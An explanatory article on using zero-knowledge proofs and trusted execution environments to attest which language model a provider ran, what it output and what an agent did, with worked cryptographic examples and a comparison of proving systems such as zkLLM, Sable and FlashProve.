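# Zero-knowledge proofs and trusted execution environments as attestations of what AI agents did or can do

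## What does it mean to attest something about an AI agent?

An attestation is evidence about a computer system that another party can check without taking the operator's word for it. Network administrators use attestations to decide whether a laptop may join a company network, and a hospital's system may require one before sending patient records to another machine. Researchers now apply the idea to artificial intelligence, to provide evidence of which model a company ran, what output it produced, or what an AI agent did with that output. They mainly use zero-knowledge proofs, which rely on mathematics, and trusted execution environments, or enclaves, which rely on hardware.

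Customers need such evidence because most of them use large language models by sending prompts to a company's server and getting text back. They don't see which model the company chose, whether it added instructions to the prompt, or whether the model called other programs along the way. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) treat the customer's problem as a statistical test. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the advertised model returns text y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for whatever the server really runs. The provider is honest if P and Q agree on every prompt the customer might send. The customer has to judge this from samples of Q, plus a reference copy of the advertised model if one is available.

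It is hard for a customer to verify which model a provider is running. Asking the model its name reveals little, because the provider can insert a hidden instruction that the model is "LLaMA", and even a truthful reply gives the model's family but not its size. Classifiers that recognise a model by its style separate unrelated models with about 98% accuracy, so they would catch a swap between such models. But when Cai and colleagues used similar classifiers to tell a model from its quantized copy (the same model with its numbers stored less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run), accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Test scores did not help much either, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on a broad multiple-choice exam and its quantized copy scored 77.84%. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions, send those to the real model, and send everything else to the cheaper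 one. The best software method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each word with those from a reference copy, so it works only if the provider discloses the probabilities and the customer has that copy.

Substitution seems to happen in practice. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to commercial models. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, but tested only three of them, on eight models each. In 11 of the 24 cases, the model's fingerprint, a pattern in its replies to chosen questions, matched a different model. Two services sold a model as GPT-5 that resembled GLM-4, a small model that anyone can download. Another model, sold as GPT-4o-mini, resembled Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B scores eleven points below GPT-4o-mini on a mathematics contest but within two points of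 it on a hard science test, so a customer who ran only the science test would not have noticed a difference. Fingerprints are not conclusive evidence. On servers whose contents the researchers knew, the method raised a false alarm 3% of the time and missed 5% of the swaps.

An auditor can do better by planting a secret statistical mark for each model in advance in the short reasoning summaries that some services display next to an answer, as in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The auditor can later test a summary for the mark without access to the server. But the mark covers only the summary, so the check can pass even if the provider writes the answer with a different model. The paper relies on attestation of the serving system to close that gap.

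### Models, harnesses and agents

A model here is a program that takes text as input and produces text as output, such as GPT-5. Its weights are the learned numbers that, together with its architecture, determine the output. Qwen2.5-7B has roughly seven billion of them. Inference means running the trained model on an input, for example giving it "Is this invoice a duplicate?" and getting "Yes".

An AI agent is a model working together with a harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, carries out its tool calls and records the results. Without a harness, the model would answer one prompt and stop. Claude Code, for example, is a harness around Anthropic's Claude models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent plans towards goals and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, as a program does when it books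 travel from start to finish. Some engineers say "scaffold" for part of what others call the harness, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026).

What an attestation of a model covers depends on what counts as part of the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) includes the weights but excludes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and any database the model consults. An operator can therefore rewrite the instructions without affecting evidence about the weights. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes a model's identity from an agent's: two deployments of the same weights are the same model, even if different prompts and tool permissions make them behave quite differently.

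A company might use an AI purchasing agent to read and pay invoices. The agent may pay invoices of up to 5,000 dollars by itself but must ask a person before paying a larger one. The company's bank and auditor want evidence that the agent follows this rule, but the model's developer will not show them the weights.

### Hashes, signatures, commitments and nonces

Both techniques use a few tools from cryptography. One is the hash, a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes. Altering one number in the purchasing agent's weights changes the hash of the file, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash.

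A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The bank can therefore check that a payment order for 4,200 dollars was signed with the company's key. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that a signed log of an agent's actions shows which key was used to sign it, but not what software was using the key. If the operator has swapped the model or switched off a safety filter, the log can still have a valid signature.

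A commitment lets a developer fix data in advance while keeping them hidden. In a simple version, the developer publishes C = H(W, r), where H is a hash function, W the weights and r a secret random number. A developer who publishes C in March cannot pass off retrained weights in June as the March ones, because the new weights would not reproduce C. The random number matters when the hidden data are easy to guess. If a developer committed to a decision without it, anyone could hash "approve" and "reject" and see which matched.

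A nonce is a number, used only once, that the checking party sends and expects to find in the signed reply. If the auditor sends a new nonce on Tuesday, the company cannot answer with a statement it signed on Monday.

Sokolov combined these tools in a small experiment. A software emulation of a security chip signed a statement containing a placeholder value for the model, a hash of the agent's recorded result, and the checker's nonce. Changing the model value, replaying an old statement, and altering the result each made the check fail. The experiment shows that the protocol works as designed, but it provides no evidence about real hardware.

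### Attester, verifier and relying party

The usual names for the parties come from *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) announced in January 2023. Its formal status is "Informational", though people sometimes call it an internet standard. It supplies an architecture and a vocabulary but prescribes no protocol. The attester produces evidence. The verifier appraises the evidence under a stated policy, usually by comparing it with reference values, which are the values that an approved system should show. The relying party uses the verifier's result to decide what to do. For the purchasing agent, the company's server could be the attester and an audit firm the verifier, and the bank would be the relying party that accepts or refuses the payment order.

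Evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a result back, and shows that result to any relying party that asks, as a traveller shows a passport. In the background-check model, the attester gives the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier of its choice, as an employer does with a candidate's references. One organisation can hold several roles, so a bank with the expertise could verify the evidence itself. But if the operator's software both produces and appraises the evidence, the outsider still has to take the operator's word.

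Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the attester that evidence can bear on, from trust, which is a choice the relying party makes. A bank might accept the audit firm's result and still refuse to let any AI agent pay its clients' bills.

Birkholz and colleagues had devices in mind, but the roles fit zero-knowledge proofs too. Cryptographers call the attester the prover.

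### Five claims

The bank or the auditor might want evidence for any of these claims:

1. Identity: the server has loaded the weights that the auditor approved.
2. Output: those weights produced the answer "approve" for invoice 318.
3. Action: the agent paid invoice 318.
4. Score: the model judged 96 of 100 test invoices correctly.
5. Capability: no message from a supplier can trick the model into approving a forged invoice.

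The identity claim is about the state of a machine at a certain time. To check it, a verifier needs a trustworthy hash of what the machine holds and the hash of the approved weights. The claim can become false minutes later, and it does not link the weights to any particular answer. As Otsuka and colleagues point out, a credential that verifies an agent's identity cannot guarantee its future behavior.

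An output claim is about a computation, y = f(W, x, r), where x is the entire input, y is the output, and r now stands for the random numbers the program uses to pick each word. Given all four values, whether the equation holds does not depend on when the computation ran or on which machine. The entire input includes any text the harness added. If the harness added "treat this supplier as approved" to x, the output claim can be true and still mislead a bank that never saw x. Running the model again is an unreliable way to check such claims. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services with the random choice switched off and compared the replies with those from their own copies of the models. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because different software and chips round numbers differently.

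Actions happen outside the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a travel agent program that ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the booking succeeded only if the airline's database contains a reservation. Similarly, a proof that the model wrote "pay invoice 318" is evidence of an instruction, but evidence of the payment must come from where the money moved, such as a receipt signed by the bank.

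A score summarizes many computations. For n questions xᵢ with answers yᵢ and a grading rule g, it is (1/n) · Σ g(xᵢ, yᵢ). It can in principle be checked like a single output, by showing that the committed weights produced each yᵢ and that the grader applied g to all of them. The score can still mislead if the developer picked the questions after seeing the answers, or ran the test ten times and reported the best run. An agent's score also depends on both the model and the harness, as Anthropic notes, so changing the harness may change the score even if the weights stay the same.

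A capability claim has to be inferred from evidence, because no record of a computation contains it. Showing that a model can do a task is easier than showing that it cannot. One verified success shows that the model managed the task at least once, under those conditions. A claim that it cannot do the task covers every prompt and harness that nobody has tried, and repeated failures may reflect a fault in the test. Anthropic's engineers write that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. Inferring what an agent will do from tests of the bare model adds further uncertainty. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers who infer an agent's behaviour from the model's answers to questions rely on an unsubstantiated assumption, since the agent receives different and more complex inputs and acts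 through different outputs. An attestation can put it beyond reasonable doubt that the model scored 96 out of 100, but whether such a model would resist a determined forger remains a matter of judgement.

### What proofs and enclaves offer

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone who holds secret data convince others that a statement about the data is true without revealing anything else about it. For example, a developer who has committed to a model's weights can prove that the model with those weights answered "approve" for a given invoice, and a bank can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the developer's computers. South (2025), in *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, applies the technique to test scores, measures of fairness and the origin of training data. If the underlying mathematical assumptions hold, a false statement has a negligible chance of passing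 the check. The main drawback is the extra computation, which is substantial for large language models.

An enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the computer's operator. The hardware issues a signed report of the software inside, so the bank can learn that the purchasing agent runs on the approved model and harness while the company keeps both confidential. The model runs at close to its normal speed, which makes enclaves the more practical choice today for large models. The bank now has to rely on the integrity of the hardware's manufacturer, as Cai and colleagues observe, instead of the company's honesty.

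## How does a zero-knowledge proof show that a model produced an output?

Suppose the purchasing agent has approved invoice 318, and the bank wants evidence that the decision came from the model the auditor accepted. The developer runs the model, computes an extra piece of data called the proof, and sends the answer and the proof to the bank.

### The statement

Let f stand for the model's architecture, the fixed series of calculations that turns weights W and an input x into an output y. The bank knows f, x and y, and it has a commitment K that the developer published in advance. The developer, as the prover, claims:

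*I know weights W and a random number s such that Com(W, s) = K and f(W, x) = y.*

Com is the commitment procedure, such as a hash. If the developer only had to show that f(W, x) = y, it could pick different weights for every invoice. The condition Com(W, s) = K requires the developer to use the weights it committed to.

The proof must show that the prover knows W. A proof that suitable weights merely exist would mean little, because there are far more possible files than possible hashes, and some file almost certainly matches any K. Cryptographers therefore require that anyone who had a successful prover program, and could run it repeatedly, could use it to compute W.

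Longer answers need a more detailed statement. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves whole replies from language models. Its statement includes the rule for choosing each token (a word or piece of a word), the maximum length, and the rule for stopping. Without a stopping rule, the beginning of any valid reply would also be valid, so a server could cut "Approve only after checking the bank details" down to "Approve". If the model chooses tokens at random, the random numbers depend on a nonce from the client, so the server can't freely choose them. The client also has to see the entire input, including any system prompt.

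### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

A proof system is complete if an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement. Proof systems for language models are not automatically complete. In Solberg's system, an unusual input can push an intermediate number outside its permitted range, and the honest prover then has to give up. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses rounding rules that prevent this for every input.

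Soundness means that a false statement has only a negligible probability of passing, however the prover cheats. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) bounds this probability at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ for a model with 32 layers. The bound assumes that the prover cannot find two inputs with the same hash or compute discrete logarithms. Nobody can compute discrete logarithms efficiently on ordinary computers, but a large quantum computer could.

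Soundness is a property of the protocol, and the program that implements it may still have bugs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced the FlashProve prototype, whose designers proved completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. But according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

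A proof system is zero-knowledge if there is a simulator for it, a program that uses only the public values to produce fake proofs that nobody can tell from real ones. The simulator can do this because it picks the verifier's random questions in advance, which a real prover cannot do. The bank could run the simulator itself, so it learns nothing about the weights from a real proof. It may still learn a little about the model from the answer "approve", as it would from any answer. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve hides only the weights, so the bank also knows the architecture.

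### Committing to the weights

The developer first commits to the weights, and many systems use a Merkle tree for this. The developer hashes small blocks of weights, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. To show that a block belongs to the tree, the prover supplies the block and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, which number 20 in a tree with a million blocks. A single hash of the file would also fix the weights, but a verifier would need the whole file to check any part of it. Wang's system publishes one root for all the layers, and the proof for each layer includes a check that its weights belong under that root.

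Solberg warns that the bank must not get K from the server, since a dishonest server could supply the commitment to another model. K should come from a public registry instead. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute K from them. If they are secret, K still fixes the weights, but the bank can't tell from K what kind of model they make.

### Turning decimals into whole numbers

Computers usually run language models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation, so the result depends on the order of the operations. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics chip may add thousands of numbers in a different order from one run to the next. The rounding difference occasionally changes a token, which may change every later token. A proof needs equations that hold exactly, so provers use a version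 of the model that computes only with whole numbers.

For example, a weight of 0.37 is multiplied by 128 and rounded to 47, and an activation (an intermediate value in the network) of 1.5 is multiplied by 16 to give 24. Dividing their product, 1,128, by 2,048 (128 × 16) gives about 0.551, while the exact answer is 0.555. Solberg stores all weights this way, as whole numbers from −127 to 127 with a shared scale for each column.

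The calculations take place in a finite field. For a prime number p, this is the set of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, and any result outside that range is replaced by its remainder after division by p. Modulo 97, for instance, 60 + 40 = 3, because 100 leaves a remainder of 3. Similarly, −3 becomes 94, because −3 + 97 = 94. Division by anything except zero is exact, so 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is 1 modulo 97.

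This wrapping could help a cheat, because 3 and 100 are the same number modulo 97. The designer has to ensure that no honest calculation gets large enough to wrap and that a dishonest one can't exploit wrapping. Solberg uses p = 2,130,706,433, which is small enough for fast arithmetic on ordinary hardware. A linear layer in his system adds at most 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers, so the total stays below about a quarter of p. Earlier systems for language models used 77-digit primes, which leave ample room for every intermediate value but make the arithmetic slower.

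The whole-number model's outputs differ somewhat from the original's. For Qwen2.5-32B, a public 32-billion-parameter model, Solberg found that the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number version's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. On two newer Qwen3 models, scores on a general knowledge exam and a set of school mathematics problems stayed within 1.7 points of the originals. The proof is not evidence about the original model's answers, so the provider has to serve the whole-number version to its customers.

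### Writing a layer as equations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer mostly multiplies matrices, which are grids of numbers, but also includes a few steps that are not simple sums or products. The prover records every intermediate value and shows that they satisfy a list of equations.

Rounding is a simple example. Suppose a layer has computed t = 1,128 and the next step divides it by 32 and rounds to the nearest whole number, q. The conditions are:

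- t = 32q + e
- −16 ≤ e < 16

The correct solution is q = 35 and e = 8. The range for e is necessary because q = 34 and e = 40 also satisfy the equation.

When Qwen2.5-32B processes 16,384 tokens, the full record contains about 600 billion values, by Solberg's count. Wang handles this size by giving each part of the model its own proof. If h₄ is the output of layer 4, the proof for layer 5 shows that applying that layer's weights to h₄ gives h₅. The proof also contains commitments to h₄ and h₅. The verifier checks that the commitment to each layer's output matches the commitment to the next layer's input, so the prover cannot switch numbers between layers. Within each layer, the verifier still needs a way to check the equations without repeating all the arithmetic.

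### Freivalds' check

Matrix products account for most of the arithmetic, and in the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check them. To check a claim that AB = C, the verifier picks a random column of numbers r and tests whether A(Br) = Cr. For square matrices with n rows, the usual way to compute AB takes n³ multiplications, while the check takes 3n² because it only multiplies matrices by columns. If n is 5,120, the width of Qwen2.5-32B, the check needs about 1,700 times fewer multiplications.

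Here is the check modulo 97, with each inner bracket giving one row of a matrix:

- A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]
- B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]
- C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]
- r = (2, 3)

The verifier first computes Br:

- 5 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 28
- 7 × 2 + 8 × 3 = 38

Multiplying A by (28, 38) gives (104, 236), which is (7, 42) modulo 97. The other side, Cr, is (19 × 2 + 22 × 3, 43 × 2 + 50 × 3). This is also (104, 236), or (7, 42) modulo 97, so the product passes the check.

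Now suppose the prover replaces the 50 in C with 51. The second entry of Cr becomes 43 × 2 + 51 × 3 = 239, which is 45 modulo 97. The verifier compares (7, 42) with (7, 45) and rejects.

A wrong product can still pass by chance. Let D be the difference between the true product and the claimed one. The check passes exactly when Dr = 0. If the product is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d. For any choice of the other entries of r, only one of the p possible values for the entry that multiplies d makes the total for d's row zero. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/p, or 1 in 97 here. Two independent checks reduce this bound to 1 in 9,409, and a larger field reduces it much further.

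This holds only if the prover commits to C before learning r. A prover that knew r = (2, 3) could change 43 to 46 and 50 to 48. The errors, 3 and −2, cancel because 3 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 0, so the second entry of Cr is still 236 and the false product passes.

Freivalds' check hides nothing, since the verifier needs all of A, B and C, and one of those matrices holds the weights. The verifier must also read every entry, which the sumcheck protocol makes unnecessary.

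### The sumcheck protocol

To use sumcheck, the prover first describes each matrix by a polynomial. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. For the matrices above, these formulas give every entry:

- a(i, j) = 1 + 2i + j
- b(i, j) = 5 + 2i + j
- c(i, j) = 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij

For example, c(1, 1) = 19 + 24 + 3 + 4 = 50. The formulas also give values at points outside the matrix, such as i = 2 and j = 3. Mathematicians call these formulas multilinear extensions, because no variable has a power above one. A larger matrix needs more variables, one for each binary digit of the row and column numbers.

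The rule for multiplying matrices says that

c(i, j) = a(i, 0) · b(0, j) + a(i, 1) · b(1, j)

and for a correct product this holds at every i and j in the field. The verifier can therefore test a single random point, say i = 2 and j = 3. There c(2, 3) = 100, which is 3 modulo 97, so the prover has to show that the sum on the right is 3.

The prover replaces the 0 and 1 in the sum with a variable k and sends the polynomial

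g(k) = a(2, k) · b(k, 3) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k².

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, which is 3 modulo 97 as required. The prover might have invented a polynomial with the right total, so the verifier also picks a random value, say k = 10, and computes g(10) = 420, which is 32 modulo 97. The true value at k = 10 is a(2, 10) · b(10, 3) = 15 × 28 = 420, so the prover passes.

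Suppose instead that C contains the false entry 51. Then c(2, 3) is 106, or 9 modulo 97, and the true g no longer has the required total. The prover could send 43 + 18k + 2k², which has that total, but at k = 10 it gives 35, while the true value is 32. Two different quadratics can agree at no more than two values of k, so the prover's chance of passing this step with a false polynomial is at most 2 in 97. The verifier's first random point also has a chance of at most 2 in 97 of failing to reveal the false entry.

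With matrices this small, the verifier saves no work. For matrices of width 5,120, the sum has 5,120 terms, which the prover pads with zeros to 8,192, or 2¹³, so the protocol takes 13 rounds. In each round, the prover sends a quadratic polynomial in one variable, and the verifier checks its values at 0 and 1 and replaces that variable with a random number. Each quadratic has three coefficients, so the verifier receives 39 numbers instead of thousands of products. A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds, so doubling the number of terms adds only one round.

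The chance of accepting a false sum is at most nd/|F|, where n is the number of rounds, d the highest degree in any variable, and |F| the number of elements in the field from which the verifier picks its random numbers. Here nd is 26, so with Solberg's prime of about two billion the bound is roughly 1 in 80 million, which is too high against someone who can keep trying. He therefore draws these random numbers from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, which reduces the bound to around 1 in 10³⁶.

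At the end, the verifier still needs the true values a(2, 10) and b(10, 3). If A holds the results of an earlier step of the model, the prover claims a value for a(2, 10) and justifies it with another sumcheck on that step. Solberg's prover works backwards in this way from the output to the input, which the verifier knows.

The prover computes b(10, 3) from the committed weights by folding them. To fold the pair (5, 6) with the random number 3, it computes (1 − 3) × 5 + 3 × 6 = 8. Folding (7, 8) in the same way gives 10. It then folds (8, 10) with the random number 10 to get b(10, 3) = (1 − 10) × 8 + 10 × 10 = 28. With a large model, the prover first encodes the weights with redundancy. It then commits to a shorter list after each fold, and the verifier checks the folding at a few random places. Because of the redundancy, cheating would create errors in many places, so a few checks would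 probably find one.

### Softmax and other non-linear steps

Transformers also use functions that addition and multiplication can't express directly. One is softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Wang also covers GELU and SiLU, smooth curves that shrink negative inputs towards zero, and normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a layer at a similar size.

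Most systems handle such functions with lookup tables. Before anyone uses the model, the designer calculates the function for every permitted input and publishes the results. The prover then shows that each input-output pair it used is in the table. Suppose three scores are 0, 1 and 2 below the highest score. A table of 1,024 · e⁻ˣ, rounded to whole numbers, gives 1,024, 377 and 139. Dividing each by their total, 1,540, gives about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, all within 0.001 of the exact softmax values. To prove that a/b = c, the prover can show that a = b · c. Solberg's system instead looks up an approximate reciprocal of the total and multiplies by it.

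The prover has to show that its entries are in the table without letting the verifier go through billions of them. Solberg uses a method called LogUp. Suppose the table contains only 3, 5 and 8, and the prover has looked up 3, 3 and 5. LogUp tests whether

1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5) = 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5) + 0/(Z − 8)

at a random Z. The left side has one fraction for each lookup, and the right side has one for each table entry, with the number of times the prover used it on top. At Z = 10, both sides are 67 modulo 97. If the prover had used 6, which is not in the table, in place of 5, the left side would be 4. The prover might try to adjust the counts to make the right side 4 as well, but it had to commit to them before it learned Z. For tables of inputs and outputs, the prover combines each pair into one number with a random multiplier. It then proves the long sums of fractions by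 sumcheck.

Wrapping lets a prover cheat here too. Modulo 97, 97 copies of a fraction add up to zero, so a prover could use a forbidden value 97 times without changing the sum. Solberg's largest example requires about 700 billion lookups, far more than his prime of two billion, so he divides them into groups of at most about a billion and checks each group separately.

Accuracy depends on the size of the table. Wang uses 65,536 entries for each function and finds an average error of 0.026% for GELU. Across a whole model, Wang found the effect on perplexity too small to measure. But the number of entries doubles with every extra binary digit of the input, so a table for inputs of 24 binary digits would need almost 17 million. To avoid such large tables, *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* describes splitting a large input into pieces of 5 to 12 binary digits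 and using a small table for each. Splitting works especially well for softmax, because e to the power of a sum is the product of the separate powers.

### Getting the random numbers from a hash

In the protocol described so far, the verifier sends each random number only after the prover has committed to its previous answer. This requires the two to stay in contact throughout, and an auditor who saw the record later couldn't rule out that they had agreed on the random numbers beforehand.

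In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published a way to remove this conversation. The prover computes each random number, or challenge, by hashing the statement and everything it would have sent so far. In Freivalds' check, r would come from a hash of A, B and C. A prover that changed C to make its errors cancel would get a different r, and the errors would almost certainly no longer cancel. The verifier recomputes the hashes to confirm that the prover used the right challenges. The developer can then attach the proof to invoice 318, and anyone can check it years later.

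The hash must include everything the prover could otherwise change. If it left out C, the prover could learn r first and then choose a false C to fit. Solberg's system adds every message from the prover to a running record and hashes that record to produce around a million challenges per proof.

A cheating prover can still try one false proof after another in private until it gets a challenge it can pass. Modulo 97, this would take about a hundred attempts. In general, computing Q hashes raises the chance of success from ε to at most about Qε. Solberg gives ε as 2⁻¹⁰³ for his system, counting a computational puzzle that adds computation to each attempt. Even after 2⁶⁰ hashes, more than a billion billion, the chance would be only about 1 in 9 trillion. This assumes that the prover can't predict the hash function's outputs any better than random numbers.

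### Hiding the weights

Sumcheck alone does not hide the weights. In the small example, the verifier learned that b(10, 3) = 28, which is an equation in the four entries of B. Four such equations at suitable points would reveal the whole matrix.

Solberg's system is not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals 153 small random samples from every column of the encoded weights. Solberg calculates that a client who kept about 19,000 proofs could recover every weight of a real model by solving linear equations. A busy service might answer that many requests in a day, so Solberg recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

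To hide the weights, the prover needs a commitment that reveals nothing about them and must disguise the values it sends during the proof. One common method adds a random polynomial to each message. In the sumcheck above, the prover would have sent g(k) = 40 + 18k + 2k². Before starting, it now commits to a random polynomial, say m(k) = 61 + 5k + 90k², and states that m(0) + m(1) is 23 modulo 97. The verifier picks a random multiplier, such as 4, and the prover sends g(k) + 4m(k), which is 90 + 38k + 71k². The verifier knows that g should sum to 3, so it checks that the new polynomial sums to 3 + 4 × 23 = 95, which it does. The verifier learns nothing new about g from the three coefficients, because any other polynomial with the same sum could have produced them with an equally likely m. If g had the wrong sum, at most one multiplier would hide the error. The prover also has to protect the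 values it opens at the end, such as b(10, 3).

FlashProve takes this further step and hides the weights. Its commitment includes a limited supply of randomness, so the developer has to make a new commitment after about 16 million requests, according to Help Net Security. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal that builds on it, uses fresh randomness in each proof for every value that depends on the weights, and so claims to need no such limit. Zero knowledge covers only the proof's contents. Anthropic warns that someone might learn about the weights from how long the prover takes, as Infobae reports, and FlashProve does not protect against this.

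### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers first applied these methods to small networks and image classifiers. zkCNN, from 2021, proved the output of convolutional networks, which recognise images by sliding small grids of weights across them. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds the results, so most of the computation is sums, which suit sumcheck. Wang's comparison of systems lists no lookup tables for zkCNN.

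Transformers needed additional techniques because they use softmax and similar functions. In 2024, zkLLM combined sumcheck for matrix products with a lookup method called tlookup. It also used a protocol called zkAttn for attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) calls zkLLM a milestone because it could handle models with up to 13 billion parameters. Qu, Sun and colleagues argued in *zkGPT* that existing proofs were too inefficient or did not support language models. They worked with models the size of GPT-2 and found more efficient ways to write the non-linear steps as equations.

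These systems left gaps in the statement they proved. Solberg objects that zkLLM and zkGPT approximate the non-linear functions without defining exactly which whole-number model the provider should serve. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier systems covered only the transformer calculation for a single inference, leaving out steps such as choosing the next token. Their system, zkAgent, covers these steps and proves an entire transcript at once. It can do this because each token in a transformer depends only on the tokens before it, so the prover can run the finished text through the model in a single pass.

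Sable and FlashProve, both from late 2026, still make different compromises. Sable proves every token of a reply, any random choices and the stopping rule, but it does not hide the model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but its default proof covers only one token, and it does not check random choices or detect a reply that the server has cut short. This description of FlashProve comes from Solberg, who built Sable.

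## How much of a language model's work can be proved, and at what cost?

In 2024, researchers needed more than 13 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model. By November 2026, Anthropic's FlashProve could prove a run of a 400-billion-parameter model with about nine seconds of work by one GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models. But FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, and proving a run takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model.

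### From minutes to seconds

*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved 2,048-token runs of models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on one A100, a data-centre GPU. For LLaMa-2-13B, the proof took 803 seconds to produce and was 188 kB. The developer also had to commit to the weights once, which took 16 minutes. In the OPT family, the largest model tested had about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its proof took only ten times as long, partly because large matrices make better use of a GPU.

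In 2025, Qu and colleagues proved a run of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. Their system, zkGPT, was nearly 185 times faster than ZKML, a 2024 system.

FlashProve works with Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. Maverick is a mixture of experts that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, using about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters. The prover handles only those parameters and loads them in pieces, so according to Help Net Security it can run on one GPU with 80 GB of memory in a computer with another 290 GB. Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic, an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

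Attestable, a start-up, claims similar speeds for Google's Gemma 4 31B model on texts of up to 16,000 tokens. The company calls these figures alpha results. In August 2026, *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an analysis by the IT company noze, noted that Attestable had published neither its code nor the name of its proof system. Nobody outside Attestable could therefore repeat the measurements or assess the soundness of the proofs.

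NanoZK, which gives each layer its own proof, has much smaller proofs, but some of its figures are projections. Wang used only a CPU and measured complete layers up to a width of 128 numbers per token, while GPT-2's layers are 768 wide. At a width of 256, the attention part alone took 184 seconds, and a complete layer needed more than the computer's 64 GB of memory.

Wang estimates the time for GPT-2 by assuming that the work grows with the square of the width and that a GPU would be 15 to 30 times faster than the processor. Tripling the width from 256 to 768 would then increase the time from 184 seconds to about 28 minutes on the processor, which a GPU would cut to between 55 and 111 seconds. Wang projects 68 seconds for the whole layer, near the optimistic end of that range. All twelve layers would take about 14 minutes one after another, or two minutes on twelve GPUs.

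The table also includes two systems that prove whole replies, zkAgent and DeepProve. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on GPT-2 and on Gemma 3, a newer model from Google. All figures are measurements unless marked as projected.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Time to verify | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMa-2-13B | One A100 GPU | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | 188 kB | 3.95 s | Sun and colleagues |
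| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | Processor with 32 threads | 21.8 s for one run | 101 kB | – | Wang |
| NanoZK (2026) | One layer of width 128 | One processor | 94 s | 5.7 kB | About 1.8 s | Wang |
| NanoZK (2026), projected | GPT-2, 12 layers | 12 GPUs | About 2 min | About 83 kB | About 30 s with 12 threads | Wang |
| zkAgent (2026) | GPT-2 | – | 0.40 s per token | – | 0.42 s for 512 tokens | Wang and colleagues |
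| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2; Gemma 3 | One machine | 174 tokens per minute; 86 tokens per minute | – | 1 to 3.7 s | Gailly and colleagues |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 GPU | 53 to 77 tokens per second | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB | 0.16 to 0.65 s | noze |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | One H100 GPU | 110 tokens per second | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 s with 24 threads | Help Net Security |

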